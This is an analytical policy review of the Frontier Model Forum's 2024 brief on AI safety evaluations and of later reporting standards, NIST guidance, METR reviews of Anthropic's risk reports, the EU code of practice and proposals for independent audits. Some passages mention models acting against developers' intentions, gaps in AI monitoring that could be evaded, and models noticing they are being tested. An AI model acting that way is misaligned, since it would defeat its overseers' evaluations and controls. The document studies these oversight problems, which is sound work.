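STREAM is much closer to a standard than the Forum's advice, because an outsider can score a company's report against its list. It would also settle several points that the 2024 brief leaves open, such as whether a figure is an average or a maximum. But a developer could get full marks for honestly reporting a bad test, because McCaslin and colleagues deliberately assess only the reporting.

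If details are too dangerous to publish, "Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations" recommends that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The public then doesn't have to rely only on the developer's word, but the statement's reliability depends on the third party's access and independence.

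A government body could also hold the hidden questions and run the tests itself. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme that does this in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Organisations give NIST private data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers never receive the test data, so they cannot train their models on it.

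AITE is a useful template for safety testing but does not yet include any safety tests. It began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks, with enough security for sensitive but unclassified data, so tests that contain classified weapons information would have to be run elsewhere. For now, there are too few tasks to predict how a model would do on others, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

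### When the hidden evidence changes the picture

Partial disclosure works best when the public and hidden parts support the same conclusion. In October 2026 METR described a case where they did not. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the report to examine Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

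Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of that report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true. Withholding such examples can be justified, since details of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it. But a company would also prefer not to publish evidence that its monitoring is weak, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to the decision.

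The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The Forum's 2024 brief covers such commercial secrets only in a passing reference to legal protections. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed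 the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of that judgement against the published evidence.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on this sort of opaque judgement. She thinks it is too early to discuss outside auditors, because companies do not yet make claims about risk that are structured enough for anyone to verify or refute.

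METR partly remedies this by negotiating the right to tell readers whether a company removed anything and whether the conclusions depended significantly on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no removed information was important except where the report noted it. A developer that hides half of a test could have an outside reviewer make the same kind of statement without revealing any questions.

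## Who used the brief, and how far standards have come

The Forum itself made the clearest documented use of the brief. On 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after publishing it, the Forum cited it in a letter to the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST. The letter responded to the institute's request for comments on NIST AI 800-1, its draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models.

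### The Forum's letter

The Frontier Model Forum (2024) praised the draft and made four requests. It asked the institute to:

- say explicitly whether it was recommending a marginal-risk approach;
- explain what counts as relevant expertise;
- put more weight on the dangers of disclosing how evaluations work;
- distinguish more clearly between models and systems.

It cited the brief for every request except the one about expertise.

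The Forum was firmer about marginal risk in the letter than in the brief, where it had only told evaluators to consider measuring it. It now called measuring marginal risk appropriate for major risks to public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons, and moved the exception for harms like bias to a footnote. It also suggested consulting microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience, who it said were "uniquely positioned" to judge how feasible a misuse would be. Virologists later overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's trial, which is a reason to be cautious about that claim.

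Eleven days before the letter, the Frontier Model Forum had said in an update that it aimed to inform and educate, not to lobby, and that it would support the work of government safety institutes where appropriate. The letter answered a public request for comments on voluntary guidance, and much of it asked for clarification. But it also asked a government body to adopt positions that the Forum's member firms had helped to write. Two of these positions, that a model should be compared with existing tools and that disclosure should be more cautious, could reduce what the guidance expected of those firms.

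### The AI Alliance's comment

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, also used the brief in its comment on the draft. IBM and Meta launched the Alliance in 2023, and Meta had joined the Forum by the time of the comment, so the two groups are not entirely separate. The Alliance said its comment did not necessarily represent any particular member's views.

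The AI Alliance complained that the draft told developers to add safeguards without adequately weighing a model's benefits or considering its marginal risk. This complaint was somewhat unfair, because the draft was voluntary, called for safeguards in proportion to the risk, and advised developers to weigh benefits when deciding how much risk to accept.

To support its argument, the Alliance quoted the brief's advice that evaluators should "in many cases" consider marginal risk, but left out the exception for cases where absolute risk matters more. The omission made little difference because the draft covered only deliberate misuse and expressly excluded bias, the Forum's main example of an exception. A bigger problem is that the Forum recommended considering marginal risk, whereas the Alliance wanted NIST to make it the standard for deciding which safeguards were proportionate.

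The Alliance had a practical reason to want marginal risk measured. The draft recommended monitoring how people use a model and being able to withdraw access, which developers of open models cannot do. If similar tools are already available, measuring marginal risk makes it easier to argue that an open model needs fewer restrictions.

The Alliance also asked NIST to build on the brief, an executive order, another NIST document and a set of safety benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons. It argued that inconsistent guidelines are especially costly for small companies. Because the Alliance was asking for consistency, its request is little evidence of how good it thought the brief was.

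### What NIST changed

The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. It went some way towards each of the Forum's requests, as a comparison of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) with the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) shows:

| The Forum's request | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
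|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Compares the model with other available tools but does not use the term | Uses the term and says the guidance applies to the risk that a model adds |
| Expertise | Suggests outside experts with "relevant expertise" | Adds examples for chemical and biological risks, including law enforcement and biodefence as well as science |
| Disclosure | Limits the sharing of details that could endanger the public | Adds that some details may be suitable only for national security authorities |
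| Models and systems | Concentrates on models, with some mention of system safeguards | Suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product, but does not define "system" |

The Forum cannot take sole credit for any of this. On marginal risk, the second draft cites a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, and the paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues. None of the second draft's 111 endnotes mentions the Forum. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft.

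Several of them also wanted a focus on marginal risk. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) asked for it on the same day as the Forum, without citing the brief. Kapoor was one of the signatories. The Princeton group wanted developers to update their comparisons as more capable open models appeared, and to look for alternatives to delaying a release when the added risk was low. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy think tank, also pointed to the other agency's approach to marginal risk.

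The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft does include changes the Alliance had asked for, such as a new section on companies other than the original developer and edits to make the guidance more useful for open models. This is weak evidence of influence, since other commenters may have asked for the same changes.

The second draft was much more detailed than the first but weaker on outside scrutiny. The first had recommended that developers rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of them, while the second made independence one of several factors to consider. The second also dropped advice that the people who receive information about a company's risk management should be independent and able to disclose its failings publicly. The Forum had not asked for either change in its letter.

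Comments on the second draft were due by 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that the guidance was meant to help carry out.

### Researchers and critics

Researchers have cited the brief, but there is little evidence that they have relied on it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) lists the brief in its references. Its text has only one dated citation of the Forum, which could refer to this brief or to another 2024 brief about the components of safety frameworks. The citation supports a point about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which fits the other brief better.

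Pistillo focuses more on what the Forum could do next. The paper reviews complaints that companies' safety frameworks are too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. One example is OpenAI's threshold of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Pistillo recommends breaking each dangerous capability down into the simpler abilities a model would need first. Companies would test for these abilities and agree in advance what to do when a model acquired them.

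The Forum's members could agree on an initial list, which national or international standards bodies would then refine with governments and academics. The main reason to start with the Forum is speed, since an international standard usually takes about three years. Computing offers a precedent, where an industry consortium developed a standard for measuring servers' energy efficiency that international bodies later adopted.

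One objection is that researchers do not understand AI well enough to make an accurate list, and that it would soon be out of date. Pistillo replies that experts could start with the parts they agree on and revise the list regularly. This is a reasonable start, but companies that write the first version may leave out abilities their own models already have. Bringing in other experts later would help only if they could reopen those decisions.

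In March 2025, Gekker, Segal and colleagues offered their own best practices in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, using examples from cybersecurity. They wrote that the field had yet to agree on a clear definition of a good evaluation. The Forum's brief, published eight months earlier, had evidently not produced that agreement.

Published criticism of the brief itself is scarce. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list it among their references and criticise the broader practice of companies "checking their own homework". They argue that publishing more information would not solve the problem, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

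This criticizes self-regulation in general, and citing the brief does not show whether they thought it was good or bad. The Forum could fairly reply that it called its advice preliminary and never presented it as a substitute for outside checks. That reply is weaker when someone treats the brief as evidence that a company tests its models properly.

### Testing the brief as a standard

The brief does not specify how many questions an evaluation needs, what score is acceptable, how often to repeat the test, who should check it, or what a company must report. An outsider therefore can't use it to show that a company has tested enough.

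For example, two companies could both reasonably say that they followed the brief after running very different evaluations. One might consult a single biologist, try three wordings of 20 dangerous requests and publish a paragraph about the results. The other might consult 30 specialists, make thousands of attempts and give an independent laboratory access to the model.

An exact standard might require a model to refuse a particular request in 300 consecutive attempts, which is about enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent. An outsider with the records could check whether the model met it. But the standard could still be a bad one if the request were unrealistic or if a 1 per cent failure rate were too high for the harm in question.

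The best argument for the Forum's caution is that if regulators had fixed a pass mark on a biology test in 2024, companies might have kept using the test after it stopped being informative, or trained their models to pass it. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern. They want auditors to protect their criteria from gaming and worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

But the immaturity of the science explains only part of the brief's vagueness. Companies can be required to state the number of attempts, the version of the model and who graded the answers before researchers agree on how dangerous a score is. STREAM, the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, shows that exact reporting rules can be written before there are exact criteria for passing.

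The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 falls between the brief and such a standard. It lists documents that could show whether a developer followed each practice. After a red-teaming exercise, for instance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests recording the team's expertise, resources, time and level of access to the model. The developer should compare these with what a real attacker would have, and either give the team extra help or account for the difference when interpreting the results.

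The draft is also more specific about what a test can prove. It suggests starting with tests that take little effort to run and are easier than the real misuse. If a model cannot find security flaws in short pieces of code, it probably cannot find them in large programs. If it does well, the developer has to run harder and more realistic tests, because success at the easy task does not show that the model could carry out an attack. This reasoning holds only if the model is trying, which is a less safe assumption now that models often consider whether they are being tested.

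Even so, the guidance sets no minimum number of attempts or common pass mark, and it lets companies use other practices if they explain why those work at least as well. An outsider with the right documents could check what a company did, but would still have to judge whether it was enough.

### What became of the series

The Forum published more detailed work after the brief. It released its general taxonomy of evaluations in December 2024 and its reporting tiers for biology in March 2025. McCaslin and colleagues also cite a separate taxonomy for biology, a brief on biosafety thresholds, and reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds and safeguards. Another Forum report in 2025 covered third-party assessments, for which the original brief had set no requirements. The Forum released its brief on multilingual testing in July 2026.

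The Forum therefore largely kept its promise to go into more depth, although much of the later work covers a single field, such as biology, or companies' safety frameworks. That change of focus makes sense because it is easier to be exact about a test of laboratory knowledge than about every possible safety evaluation, and because companies use the frameworks to decide how to respond to results.

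The later publications are still advice written by the industry for itself. Their greater detail makes it easier for outsiders to see where a company has departed from the advice, but the Forum's briefs do not require companies to follow it or explain why they have not.

### Rules from governments

The European Union has gone furthest in making evaluation a legal requirement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act, which applies whether or not they sign the code.

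According to Pistillo, an early draft of the code asked companies to identify the steps by which a model could cause serious harm and, where possible, to define levels of risk on a scale comparable between companies. Comparison is difficult when each framework uses its own definitions.

The final code came out in July 2025. A company following it reports its evaluations to the EU's AI Office when it puts a model on the market, and normally has independent outsiders evaluate the model too. Exceptions include cases where the company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. Five of the Forum's six members signed the code, while Meta declined.

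These duties fill two of the gaps in the Forum's brief, on outside checks and reporting. But companies still set their own limits on acceptable risk, so two signatories could get the same result and reach different decisions. The code is closer to a standard for assessing and reporting risk than one for how safe a model must be.

NIST's early 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, is narrower. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. Benchmarks are a sensible place to start because they are easier to repeat than trials with people or red-teaming exercises. But they are also further from real misuse, so even a very exact benchmark standard would leave out much of the Forum's subject. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes that works on measurement published its own practice document.

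The code of practice, NIST AI 800-2 and the network's document all came after the Forum's brief, but that is not evidence that the brief caused them. The EU was drafting its law before the Forum existed, and many other researchers and agencies were working on evaluation methods.

### A standards authority run by industry?

In September 2026, news reports said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all founders of the Forum, were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such an authority could write requirements, whereas the Forum has mostly offered advice. Companies that have tested frontier models could probably write them faster than an international standards body.

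The proposals Brundage and colleagues published eight months earlier are a useful standard for judging such a plan. They want a non-profit body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Industry expertise would help the body keep up with the technology, but the government would have the final say over its standards. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and companies could not shop around for a favourable verdict.

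They also distinguish four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor can verify without relying on the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the first level. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would get more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

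An industry authority could therefore publish exact standards and still be unable to verify that its founders met them. Its independence would depend on who approved the standards, who paid the auditors and what happened when a founder failed. If the three companies controlled all of these, the authority would have the same conflict of interest as the Forum but would have more influence over what counts as safe.
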